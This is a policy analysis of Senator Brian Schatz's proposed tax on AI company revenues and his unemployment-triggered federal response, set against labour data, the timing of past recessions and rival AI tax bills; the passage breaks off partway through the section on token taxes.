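# Senator Brian Schatz's plan to tax AI companies to support displaced workers

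## What Schatz's office announced and where the two bills stand

Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, has proposed two US federal bills to protect workers as artificial intelligence changes the labour market. The first would tax the revenues of AI companies and spend the money on retraining. The second would start an automatic response across the federal government when unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two quarters. Schatz has published neither bill. Almost all public information about them comes from Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills*, a short news story of 27 February 2026 based on an outline from his office.

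### The tax bill

Schatz's office described the tax to Axios as a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on AI company revenues. Axios reported no definition of "AI company" from the office; this report uses the term for firms that sell AI models or services built on them. The tax would fund a worker retraining programme, which would provide health benefits and a stipend for living costs during training.

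The bill would also subsidise state and local governments to employ displaced workers and require the federal government to retrain workers for jobs in its agencies.

A displaced worker is someone who has lost a job because the employer cut it, such as a clerk whose department closed. The term excludes workers fired for their own conduct, such as theft. It is unknown whether the bill would require proof that AI caused the cut.

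Schatz's office has not publicly settled several details of the plan. Axios linked the tax to the retraining programme but did not say whether the hiring subsidies would draw on the same money or on general funds. The federal duty could apply to people laid off by private employers or to existing federal staff whose own posts are changing. The first seems more likely, because Axios put the duty in the same sentence as the subsidies for hiring displaced workers. It is also unclear whether the retraining is only for people already out of work. Stocktwits' *AI Tax Coming?*, a summary of the Axios story, described "a national retraining initiative for displaced workers", but Axios wrote only of worker retraining.

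### What kind of tax it is

An excise tax is a tax on a particular good, service or activity, like the federal taxes on petrol and cigarettes. Firms owe it whether or not they make a profit. Suppose an AI company takes in $1 billion in a year and spends $1.2 billion. It would owe no corporate income tax for that year because it made a loss, but a 2% excise tax on its revenue would still cost it $20 million.

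Members of Congress use the term "excise tax" for different things. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon has proposed an excise tax on operators of US data centres, structured as a gross receipts tax, Thomson Reuters reported. A gross receipts tax applies to everything a firm takes in before it subtracts costs, so Wyden's proposal resembles Schatz's in form. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has drafted the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would impose "an excise tax on systemically important AI activity". Under that bill, however, the government would collect shares in the companies, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). A drafter can therefore infer little from the word "excise" and more from the fact that Schatz's outline taxes revenue.

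A progressive tax rate rises with the amount taxed, so larger firms pay a larger share of their revenue. If the rate were 1% on the first $1 billion of revenue and 3% on everything above it (invented figures), a firm with $500 million in revenue would owe $5 million, or 1%. A firm with $10 billion in revenue would owe $10 million on the first billion and $270 million on the other nine, or 2.8% in total.

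Non-deductible means that a firm may not subtract the tax from its income when calculating its corporate income tax. Firms can deduct most ordinary business costs, and the Tax Foundation, a think tank that has criticised several AI tax proposals, points out that they can fully deduct what they pay their workers. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, a profitable firm that paid $100 million in a deductible excise tax would save $21 million in income tax, so its net cost would be $79 million. If the tax were non-deductible, the net cost would be the full $100 million. A firm that is losing money has no income tax bill to reduce, so the difference is smaller at first, but a deductible tax would still add to the losses it could set against profits in later years.

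### Who would owe it

The tax in Schatz's outline falls on firms that sell AI, not on companies that adopt it and then cut staff. If an insurer bought a customer service chatbot and closed its call centre, the firm that sold the chatbot would owe tax on the fee and the insurer would owe nothing. The seller would owe the same amount if the insurer had kept every employee.

The mistake is understandable because the bills are about layoffs, which are mostly made by the firms adopting AI. Stocktwits correctly described the tax as one on revenue generated by AI companies, but it introduced the two measures as a response to "labor market risks linked to AI adoption", which could lead a quick reader to think the adopting firms would pay. Some rival proposals also use broader language. In *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), Senator Mark Kelly's office refers to "companies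 benefiting the most from AI", which could include heavy users as well as sellers.

Adopters might still bear some of the cost, because AI companies could pass part of the tax on in their prices. The insurer would then pay some of the tax indirectly, even though it wouldn't file a return for it.

It is harder to tell how the tax would apply to companies that sell AI alongside many other products. "AI company revenues" could mean the revenue a company earns from AI, or all the revenue of any company that counts as an AI company. If a technology group had sales of $300 billion, of which $20 billion came from AI, the tax would apply to fifteen times as much revenue under the second reading as under the first. Sanders's bill addresses this by covering only companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue and requiring them to separate their AI business from the rest, Axios reported in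 June 2026. Schatz's office has announced no equivalent rule. A company that built AI only for its own use and sold none would presumably fall outside the tax, though that also depends on a definition that has not been made public.

### The unemployment bill

Schatz's second bill would start what his office called "an automatic, whole of government response" if unemployment exceeded 5.5% for two quarters. This kind of condition, called a trigger, is written into law in advance, so the response would start without a new vote in Congress.

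Once the trigger was met, federal grant and loan programmes, regulators and policymakers would have to give priority to their decisions' effects on employment. Axios gave no examples, but an agency with two sound applications and money for only one construction project would presumably favour the project that employed more people. How far regulators would have to go, and whether jobs could outweigh safety or cost, would depend on the bill's text.

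The reported response would change how agencies make decisions. Axios mentioned no extra unemployment benefit, new public jobs or additional money in this bill. All the spending is in the tax bill, and nothing in the outline delays it until the trigger is met. As far as is publicly known, meeting the trigger would not raise the tax either. A rival House bill would raise its tax rates as unemployment rose, according to Fortune (2026). Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced that bill on 7 August 2026, as his office announced in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026).

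The argument for a trigger is that AI could change the workforce faster than Congress can agree on a response, a worry Axios raised in the same story. If Congress passes the rule early, it does not have to reach agreement during a slump. But the rule then has to be precise, and the published version is loose. Stocktwits described the condition as national unemployment above 5.5% for two consecutive quarters. "National" and "consecutive" are reasonable guesses, but neither word appears in the Axios story. Axios also did not report what would end the response.

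### What the outline leaves out

Axios named no cosponsors and gave no title for either bill. It reported no tax rates, no revenue threshold below which a firm would pay nothing, and no definition of an AI company. It also did not report who would qualify for the programmes, how large the stipend would be, how long it would last or what share of a public employee's wage the subsidy would cover. There was no estimate of what the tax would raise or what the programmes would cost, so any such figure is an illustration and should be presented with its assumptions.

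### Schatz and his other AI bills

In his statement to Axios, Schatz listed the dangers as "massive job losses, increased workplace surveillance, and weaker bargaining power for workers". He called for investment in training, stronger protections for workers, and broader sharing of the benefits of AI. The two bills would provide for investment in training and, through the tax, some sharing of those benefits. As Axios described them, they contain no rules on surveillance or on workers' rights against their employers.

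Those rules came in another pair of bills, separate from the February plan. On 18 June 2026 Schatz joined Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts in introducing the No Robot Bosses Act and the Stop Spying Bosses Act, as Markey's office announced in *Senators Markey and Schatz Introduce No Robot Bosses Act* (2026). The first would bar employers from relying on automated systems for decisions such as hiring and firing, and would let workers choose a human manager instead of an algorithm. The second would limit the data employers collect on their staff. The provisions Markey's office listed include neither a tax nor an unemployment trigger.

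Schatz's other AI bills of 2026 mostly concern safety and the power to regulate. His office announced the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. Schatz also tried, with Senators Mark Warner of Virginia and Andy Kim of New Jersey, to force a vote on a bill that would create an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and require developers to share new models with the government before release (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*).

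Schatz's committee seats suit the spending side of the jobs plan better than the tax side. The U.S. Senate lists him on Appropriations, Commerce, Foreign Relations, Indian Affairs (as vice chairman) and the Select Committee on Ethics. He belongs to the Appropriations subcommittee that covers the Department of Labor and the Commerce subcommittee that covers consumer protection, technology and data privacy. He does not sit on the Finance Committee, which handles tax bills.

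Schatz has risen in his party since February. Democrats won control of the Senate in the 3 November 2026 elections, and on 1 December their senators unanimously elected him majority whip for the Congress that begins in January 2027, according to Maui Now's *Schatz unanimously elected Majority Whip for 120th Congress* (2026). The whip, who ranks second among Senate Democrats, gauges support for bills and tracks votes. Schatz had been deputy secretary of the Democratic caucus since 2023, according to Stanton's *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team* (2026). In his statement on the new post, he spoke of lowering costs for families in Hawaii and winning federal resources for the state, but did not mention AI.

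### Whether he has introduced either bill

As of 6 December 2026, there is no public sign that Schatz has introduced either bill. Axios reported more than nine months earlier that he planned to introduce both "in the coming months", but no bill number or text has appeared in news coverage.

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a survey by a research organisation that studies AI governance, covers six bills on AI and jobs that members introduced between 15 March 2025 and 15 March 2026. Neither of Schatz's bills is among them, but that period ended barely two weeks after the Axios story, so the survey is weak evidence about the rest of the year. The lack of any later announcement is better evidence that he has not introduced them. Casar and Kelly both publicised their bills when they introduced them, and Schatz and his cosponsors did the same with their other AI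 legislation. A senator this prominent could introduce a tax bill without announcing it, but that would be odd. Anyone who intends to cite the status of the bills should first confirm it on Congress.gov, the official register of federal legislation.

Bills that have not become law lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so Schatz would have to reintroduce anything he filed in December. His party will have the Senate majority in the new Congress, and its senators are already debating how to put guardrails around AI quickly, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Schatz may be holding the jobs bills until then, or he may have dropped them.

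## Measuring AI job losses and setting the 5.5% unemployment trigger

Schatz's second bill would have no effect until unemployment exceeded 5.5% for two quarters. In November 2026 the rate was 4.0%, lower than a year earlier. Whether 5.5% is a sensible threshold depends on how many jobs AI is eliminating now and how well the unemployment rate would reflect further losses.

### What the official figures show

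The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that has no job and is looking for one. The labour force is everyone who is working or looking for work, so a jobless person who stops looking is no longer counted as unemployed or as part of the labour force. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), released on 4 December, 6.868 million people were unemployed in November out of a labour force of 170.505 million. A year earlier, 7.781 million were unemployed and the rate was 4.5%.

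The unemployment rate fell because the labour force shrank by just over a million from a year before, while employment fell by only about 123,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, wrote that the rate had fallen for what economists call the wrong reason. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of around 90,000. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, whom Rainey quoted, saw the same jobs report as a sign of strength, reasoning that the economy has little room to add jobs because few people are idle.

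Those readings are hard to tell apart because the rate does not distinguish contented retirees from discouraged job-seekers. The bureau counted 5.5 million people outside the labour force who wanted a job, but that number fell by 547,000 in November. Most of the drop in participation came between November 2025 and January 2026, with little net change since. The bureau normally updates the population estimates behind its survey in January, so part of the drop may come from revised estimates.

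The release does not attribute any job gains or losses to AI. Unemployment among graduates aged 25 and over was 2.4%, down from 2.9% a year earlier. It would probably have risen if AI had displaced many experienced office workers who were still looking for work. Financial firms have shed 129,000 jobs since May 2025, but interest rates or mergers could explain that as easily as AI. AI is also adding some jobs for now. Rainey said AI investment helped manufacturing gain 13,000 jobs in November.

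### Payroll records and young workers

The clearest sign that AI is affecting employment comes from payroll data. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing more than 26 million US workers. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using earlier ratings, made with GPT-4, of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could take on.

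Across all ages, they found no widespread displacement. Employment in the sample rose about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Workers aged 22 to 25 fared worse. Their employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 jobs instead of 110 for every original 100), compared with a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

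Firms made this adjustment mostly by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. This is a problem for both of Schatz's bills. A graduate who never gets a first job has not lost one, so programmes for displaced workers might exclude the group with the strongest evidence of harm.

Whether AI caused the gap is less certain. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the economists' own summary, calls the patterns descriptive. Several findings point towards AI, though. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it persists outside technology firms and computer occupations. It also appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to carry out tasks outright, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to assist their own work. The economists measured this difference with data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's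 AI model.

However, the gap shrinks after accounting for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The sample leans towards large firms and exposed occupations, and it includes only firms that survived the whole period. Earlier versions of the paper led with estimates that adjusted for each firm's overall hiring, which put the decline at 13% and later 16%. Those estimates proved more sensitive to technical choices after the data were improved, and the paper now leads with the simpler comparison. There is therefore fairly good evidence that entry-level hiring has weakened in these occupations, but weaker evidence on how much of that is due to AI.

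### Studies that find no broad effect

Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite several studies by other researchers that looked for an economy-wide effect and did not find one. One of these, a 2025 study by Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution, found that the mix of US occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did when the internet was spreading. Humlum and Vestergaard, also in 2025, linked surveys of Danish workers' chatbot use to official records of their pay and hours and found average effects close to zero.

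These results are compatible with the payroll study. Young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so a sharp fall in their employment may not show up in a national average.

Witnesses took a similar view at a Senate subcommittee hearing on 29 July 2026, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, said early evidence did not show broad job losses from AI. She thought the figures for young workers looked more like slower hiring than layoffs, and that part of the slowdown might predate the main generative models. Ken Clark, who runs a workforce investment group in Indiana, was more worried about losing jobs where people gain experience than about mass unemployment. Justin Heck of Opportunity@Work, which promotes hiring by skill, warned that automating the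 demanding parts of a job could cut off a company's supply of future managers. The witnesses were mostly interpreting existing evidence, so the hearing adds little independent support.

The chair, Republican Jim Banks of Indiana, and the senior Democrat, John Hickenlooper of Colorado, used the hearing to promote the AI Workforce PREPARE Act. The bill would add questions about AI to federal surveys and require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff.

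### Why past data may not limit future losses

The payroll figures stop in June 2026, so they reflect the systems that firms had adopted by then, and firms take time to change their hiring after they adopt a tool. The exposure ratings are older still, because they describe what a GPT-4-generation model could plausibly do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI scores on software engineering benchmarks rose from 4.4% to 71.7% between 2023 and 2024. They make no forecast, but say future effects will depend partly on continued progress in the technology.

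Job losses also may not rise steadily as AI improves. If software can do nine of a bookkeeper's ten tasks, the firm still needs someone for the tenth, and the bookkeeper may handle more accounts. Once the software can do the tenth task too, the firm may not need a bookkeeper. Years of stable employment would therefore be weak evidence about later job losses.

There are reasons to expect less disruption. If AI makes a service cheaper, customers may buy so much more of it that employment rises. During earlier waves of technology, people stayed employed and real wages rose. But those technologies left people a wide range of work that machines could not do, and more capable AI might not. Current data give good reason to reject claims that mass displacement has already happened, but they are a poor guide to how bad job losses could be in 2027 or 2028. This uncertainty is a reason to put a trigger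 in place early, provided it is tied to the right measure.

### What "exceeds 5.5% for two quarters" could mean

The condition that Schatz's office gave Axios leaves several choices to the drafter. The natural reading is to average the monthly unemployment rates over each quarter. If the rates were 5.2%, 5.6% and 5.9%, the average would be just under 5.6% and the quarter would count. It would not count under a stricter rule that required every month to exceed 5.5%.

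The law should also require the two quarters to be consecutive. Otherwise, one quarter above 5.5% in 2027 and another in 2031 would arguably satisfy it. Rounding can also affect whether a quarter counts. Monthly rates of 5.5%, 5.5% and 5.6% average 5.53%, which exceeds the threshold, but an agency that rounded to one decimal place would get 5.5%, which does not.

An unemployment trigger needs rules for missing and revised data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics never collected unemployment figures for October 2025 because of the government shutdown, so the last quarter of that year has data for only two months. Each January, the bureau also revises the previous five years of seasonally adjusted figures, which are corrected for regular patterns such as holiday hiring. A revision could show that the trigger should have taken effect a year earlier or not at all.

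A workable clause might therefore apply when the seasonally adjusted national unemployment rate averages more than 5.5% in each of two consecutive calendar quarters, using first-published figures and leaving the averages unrounded. It would also need a rule for missing months. This wording is illustrative and does not come from Schatz. These choices would matter even more in Casar's bill, where tax rates rise with unemployment.

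### When the trigger would have fired

The table applies this reading and two faster rules to the official monthly unemployment rates from the past four recessions. The first faster rule is from a bill that Wyden and Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado introduced in 2025. It requires only one three-month average at or above 5.5%, according to the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) from Bennet's office. The second is the Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 as a trigger for automatic payments to households. It applies when the three-month average rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level in the previous 12 months.

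Each entry gives the month when the deciding figures came out and the delay since the recession began. The recession start dates come from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the private body that dates US recessions. The calculations use today's revised unemployment rates (series LNS14000000), so using the figures as first published could shift a date slightly.

| Recession began | Above 5.5% for two quarters | Three-month average of 5.5% or more | Sahm rule |
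|---|---|---|---|
| July 1990 | January 1991 (6 months) | October 1990 (3 months) | November 1990 (4 months) |
| March 2001 | July 2002 (16 months) | January 2002 (10 months) | July 2001 (4 months) |
| December 2007 | January 2009 (13 months) | August 2008 (8 months) | March 2008 (3 months) |
| February 2020 | October 2020 (8 months) | May 2020 (3 months) | May 2020 (3 months) |

Schatz's trigger would have been the slowest to respond in all four recessions. Unemployment averaged 5.7% in the third quarter of 1990 and 6.1% in the fourth, and the response would have begun about two months before the recession ended. In the same quarters of 2008, unemployment averaged 6.0% and 6.9%.

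Unemployment averaged exactly 5.5% in the last quarter of the 2001 recession. That quarter would not have counted toward the trigger, which requires unemployment to exceed 5.5%. The trigger would have fired only after the first two quarters of 2002, when unemployment averaged 5.7% and 5.8%, eight months after the recession ended. With a threshold of "at or above" 5.5%, it would have fired in April 2002.

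Unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020, and averaged 13.0% in the second quarter and 8.8% in the third. The response would not have started until October, by which time the rate had almost halved.

Aid that starts late can still help, because unemployment often keeps rising after a recession ends. It peaked 17 months after the trigger date in the first case, 11 in the second and nine in the third. Aid would have reached many people in those slumps, but none of those who lost their jobs in the opening months.

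The test also shows why the bill needs a rule for ending the response. If the response had ended after the first quarter with unemployment at or below 5.5%, the one that began in 2009 would have lasted until mid-2015. The one after the 1990 recession would have ended in April 1995 and begun again that October, even though the economy was growing, because unemployment averaged just under 5.7% in the second and third quarters.

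### The Sahm rule and extended unemployment benefits

The Sahm rule is faster because it measures change. A rise from 4.0% to 4.6% can be the start of a recession even though 4.6% is a low rate by historical standards. But the rule is also more likely to give false alarms. The July 2024 figures triggered it, and no recession followed that year.

The Sahm rule could also miss a slow loss of jobs to AI. If unemployment rose by 0.4 points a year from its present level, it would pass 5.5% in just under four years without meeting the rule. A fixed threshold would catch that, so there is a good case for using both. The 2025 bill did so, and either its 5.5% test or a national rise of 0.5 points would have been enough.

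Federal law already contains an unemployment trigger. The Extended Benefits programme provides extra weeks of unemployment benefit, normally up to 13, in states with high unemployment. Its basic test uses the insured unemployment rate, which counts only people receiving benefits. That rate must be at least 5% and at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. States may adopt an alternative test based on total unemployment, which requires a rate of at least 6.5% and has a similar comparison to earlier years. Because of these comparisons, the extra benefits can stop during a long slump once unemployment stops rising.

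The insured unemployment rate would be a poor way to detect the effects of AI. *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, from the inequality think tank Equitable Growth, cites a 2022 official finding that almost 75% of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied for benefits. Graduates looking for a first job usually cannot claim them at all. Schatz's choice of total unemployment is better on this point because it counts anyone who is out of work and looking for a job.

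### How many lost jobs it would take

With November's labour force of 170.505 million, a 5.5% unemployment rate would mean 9.38 million people out of work and looking, 2.5 million more than there were that month. The rate would have to stay above 5.5% for two quarters to meet Schatz's trigger. Fewer than a million more unemployed people would trigger the Sahm rule, if the recent three-month average of 4.1% is the low point for the year.

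What displaced workers do next affects the result as much as how many there are:

| Illustration, using November 2026 figures | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|
| No change | 4.0% |
| 1 million lose their jobs and keep looking | 4.6% |
| 1 million lose their jobs and stop looking | 4.1% |
| 2.5 million lose their jobs and keep looking | 5.5% |
| 4.8 million lose their jobs and half stop looking | 5.5% |

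The last row represents almost 3% of all employed people. AI alone could cause job losses on that scale, and the unemployment rate would only just have reached the threshold.

Something like this has already happened on a smaller scale. In November 2025, it would have taken about 1.65 million more unemployed people to bring the rate to 5.5%. A year later it would have taken 2.5 million more, although fewer people had jobs. If the share of adults in the labour force had stayed at its November 2025 level, and all the extra people had been looking for work without success, the rate would have been about 5.1%. That is an upper estimate, since many of those people have no doubt retired or gone back to study, but the gap between it and the actual rate shows how much the rate depends on whether people without jobs keep looking for work.

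Drafters could reduce this problem by adding a test based on the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs. That share does not rise when people stop looking for work, and retirement has little effect on it.

### What a duty to prioritise employment could mean

For a grant programme, the strength of the duty to prioritise employment depends on how the agency scores applications. Suppose it awards up to 80 points for general merit and up to 20 for jobs. A project scoring 70 for merit and 5 for jobs would lose, 75 to 78, to one scoring 60 and 18. If the agency considered jobs only to break ties, the first project would win.

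Either version needs a rule for counting jobs. Applicants have an incentive to overstate how many they will create. A subsidised warehouse that hires 300 people may also take business from another that then lays off 200. A lender would also have to decide how to compare 500 construction jobs lasting a year with 50 permanent ones.

The duty is harder to apply to regulators. A transport agency deciding whether to allow driverless lorries on a motorway might have to weigh drivers' jobs against road safety. The bill could require the agency only to publish an estimate of the jobs at stake, or it could let the agency refuse approval to protect those jobs. Allowing refusal would be a much larger change, and agencies required by statute to put safety first would need to know which law prevailed. The outline also applies the duty to "policymakers", an even vaguer term. The Federal Reserve already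 has a legal duty to pursue both maximum employment and stable prices, and putting employment first would upset that balance.

The obvious precedent is the Full Employment and Balanced Growth Act of 1978, usually known as the Humphrey-Hawkins Act after its sponsors, Senator Hubert Humphrey and Representative Augustus Hawkins. Early versions of the bill would have given people an enforceable right to a job, but Congress removed that provision. The final Act set a goal of 4% unemployment within five years, along with goals for lower inflation. It required the president to publish economic targets and the Federal Reserve to report to Congress twice a year. It allowed public jobs only after two years, and only if the president found that other measures were failing. It provided no automatic funding for them.

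In 1983, the year of the deadline, unemployment averaged 9.6%. The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates sharply to bring down inflation, and the Act did not require it to put employment first. The Act changed what officials had to explain in public, and the twice-yearly reports to Congress continue today. But there is little sign that it affected officials' decisions when employment conflicted with another goal.

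Even a specific duty can be unenforceable. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to continually evaluate the job losses its rules may cause. The coal company Murray Energy sued the agency for failing to do so and won in a lower court. In 2017 a federal appeals court threw the case out because the law left the agency too much discretion over how and when to act. If Schatz wants a duty that courts will enforce, the bill should name the document each agency must produce, set a deadline and say who can sue.

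Many grant programmes run on annual cycles and major regulations often take more than a year, so a response that began 6 to 16 months into a recession might not produce jobs until well into the recovery. As reported, the bill contains no funding that could be paid out sooner.

### Wyden's unemployment insurance bill

Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act would pay unemployed people directly. He released it as draft legislation on 23 October 2026 with Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, Bennet and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The act is separate from his tax on data centres, which he presented as a way to fund help for workers.

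The first part would set minimum standards for the benefits that states pay. The draft text, the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), would require states to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits. The weekly benefit would be 75% of a worker's average weekly pay in their best recent quarter, up to a state maximum of at least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. For example, a worker who earned $1,200 a week would qualify for $900, but a state with an average weekly wage of $1,300 could cap the benefit at $867. States could wait until January 2028 to comply, which would be too late for anyone who lost a job in 2027.

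The second part would rewrite the Extended Benefits programme and have the federal government pay its full cost, where it now pays half. The 2025 bill, which the new one builds on, set out the steps in detail:

| Three-month average unemployment | Weeks of extended benefits (2025 bill) |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 13 |
| 6.5% | 26 |
| 7.5% | 39 |
| 8.5% | 52 |

Either the state or the national unemployment rate could trigger the first step. The 2026 bill probably keeps much of this. Blake (2026) reported in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, which matches the top step. Readers can check the lower steps in sections 202 and 203 of the draft.

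News accounts may understate how long benefits could last. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) said the bill would double benefits to 52 weeks. In the 2025 bill, the 52 weeks were extended benefits, which begin after regular benefits end, so a worker with 26 weeks of regular benefits could receive 78 weeks in all.

The bill would also pay "transition wages" to displaced workers who retrain, and a jobseeker's allowance to people outside the regular system. In the 2025 version, the allowance was $250 a week, normally for 26 weeks, and it covered people entering the labour force for the first time. Schatz's outline does not clearly cover the young people in the payroll study who were never hired, but the new bill would reach them if it keeps that rule.

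The case for making all this automatic rests partly on what happened after the 2007–09 recession. Senator Bennet's office (2024) points out that expanded benefits lapsed while unemployment was near 10% because Congress could not agree to renew them. NELP, an advocacy group that has also endorsed the new bill, says in *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers* that each dollar of benefits produces $1.90 of economic growth in a downturn. That is a supporter's figure, but the mechanism is plausible because people without wages tend to spend their benefits quickly.

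Wyden's approach is a stronger response to sudden unemployment than Schatz's. Extended benefits could start after one three-month average instead of two full quarters, would grow as conditions worsened, and would reach people through existing payment systems. Schatz's bill aims to increase the number of jobs available, which benefits alone do not do. Congress could pass both and use one set of triggers for them.

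### Telling AI from an ordinary recession

One objection to Schatz's trigger is that a national unemployment rate cannot show why people are out of work. The trigger would have activated in all four recessions since 1990 and again in 1995, and AI caused none of these episodes. A bill presented as protection against AI could end up responding only to job losses from other causes, such as oil prices and banking crises.

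GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and a trigger that required proof of the cause could stall in disputes over individual employers' motives. *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, from the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, avoids the question by calling for a stronger safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason".

That reply is persuasive for income support, because people who are laid off need money whatever the cause, but it is weaker for measures meant to create jobs. After an ordinary recession, many employers eventually hire for the same kinds of work, so temporary measures can support people until then. If AI has eliminated insurance clerks' jobs, prioritizing construction grants will help some of them but leave others with no job they can do. The response might also end as soon as the unemployment rate fell, even if it fell because the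 clerks had stopped looking for work.

The trigger is more likely to miss job losses caused by AI than to be set off by something else. Suppose young people would have held 3 million jobs in AI-exposed occupations if hiring had kept pace (an invented figure). A 19% shortfall would be 570,000 jobs. Even if everyone affected were unemployed and still looking for work, the national unemployment rate would rise by only about a third of a point. Young people entering these occupations could therefore struggle as a group while national unemployment stayed below 4.5%.

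State triggers would help where losses were concentrated in one region, and the 2025 bill allowed either a state or a national rate to count. Triggers based on occupation would be more precise, and some of the data exist. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) now updates the ADP comparison every month. But tying federal spending to one private company's records would be unwise, especially when the researchers who know them best have already changed their main measure. At the July hearing, Palagashvili suggested adding occupations to the wage records that employers already file. Officials could then see which jobs were shrinking, including those where firms had simply stopped hiring.

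## Choosing what to tax

Schatz's outline would tax the revenue of AI companies. Other members of Congress have proposed taxing tokens, data centres, electricity, advertising or company shares. Each of these taxes would fall on a different set of firms.

Gordon and Patel complained in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that lawmakers were debating which tax to use before they had settled what it should do. Schatz's purpose is fairly clear. He wants to raise money for displaced workers, which calls for a tax base that grows as AI takes over paid work and that firms cannot easily avoid.

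### The rival proposals

| Proposal and base | Who pays | Threshold | Rate | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schatz's outline: revenue | AI companies, undefined | None announced | Progressive, no figures | None announced |
| Casar, H.R. 10044: token value or AI revenue | Firms that develop, modify or sell access to large AI models; some firms that run open-weight models | No revenue figure in public summaries | 2% of token value or 3% of revenue, whichever yields more; both rise with unemployment | Some research and nonprofit uses |
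| Wyden: data centre receipts | Operators of US data centres | Excludes small local operators that do not serve the largest cloud companies | "Low single-digit" | Internet infrastructure, small in-house IT, part of pre-2024 equipment |
| Warner: loss of a tax break | Owners of AI data centres | One graphics chip and 20% AI use | No new tax; ends immediate write-offs for five years | Equipment already in service |
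| Warren: data centre energy | Data centre operators | None given | Higher for the largest, no figures | None given |
| Salinas, H.R. 10102: data centre electricity | Data centres | Over 1 megawatt of capacity | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Smaller sites |
| Kelly, S. 5518: digital advertising, AI usage and "excess profits" | The largest technology companies | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
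| Sanders, S. 4825: company shares | Firms in AI services, data centres, chips or robotics | Over $200 million a year in AI receipts | New shares equal to half the company | None listed |

The Wyden row is based on *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), an August white paper by the Senate Finance Committee's Democratic staff. Final figures should come from the draft text that Wyden released on 23 October, according to the committee's announcement. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reports that Warren made her proposal in a Time op-ed rather than a bill, so the table includes a similar bill from Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon.

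Four invented firms show what each base would catch:

- The model seller earns $10 billion a year from US customers who pay for access to its AI model. It sells nothing else.
- The cloud company sells $30 billion of office software a year. Every subscription includes an AI assistant at no separate price, which the company runs in its own data centres.
- The retailer runs an open-weight model on its own servers to answer shoppers' questions. "Open-weight" means that the developer has published the trained model for others to download and run.
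- The foreign developer made that model. It gives the download away and earns $300 million a year by running the model for US customers on servers abroad.

### Revenue

A revenue tax would apply to all of the model seller's $10 billion, a figure the firm already records in its accounts. The cloud company is harder to tax because none of its $30 billion is labeled as AI revenue. Depending on how the law is written, the tax could apply to all, some or none of that money.

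The retailer sells clothes and furniture, so it would owe nothing even if its model had replaced a call centre. If it had bought the same service from the model seller, the fee would have counted toward the tax. The tax would therefore give large firms a reason to run AI themselves.

The tax would cover the foreign developer's $300 million only if the law applied to sellers abroad. Its free downloads produce no revenue to tax. But if a US cloud firm hosted the model and charged for access, that firm would owe tax on the charges.

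### Tokens and model access

Casar's bill charges a firm either 2% of the market value of its tokens or 3% of the total of its AI services revenue and certain dealings with affiliated companies, whichever is larger. The U.S. House's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), the official record of the bill, dates its introduction to 6 August, a day before Casar's announcement.

Because the revenue rate is higher, the token calculation raises a firm's tax only when its tokens are worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue. The model seller would owe $300 million on its $10 billion of revenue. If it also ran a popular free chatbot, and all its tokens were worth $18 billion at market prices, it would owe $360 million instead. Casar's "token tax" would therefore work as a revenue tax for most sellers, with the token calculation covering AI that firms give away or underprice.

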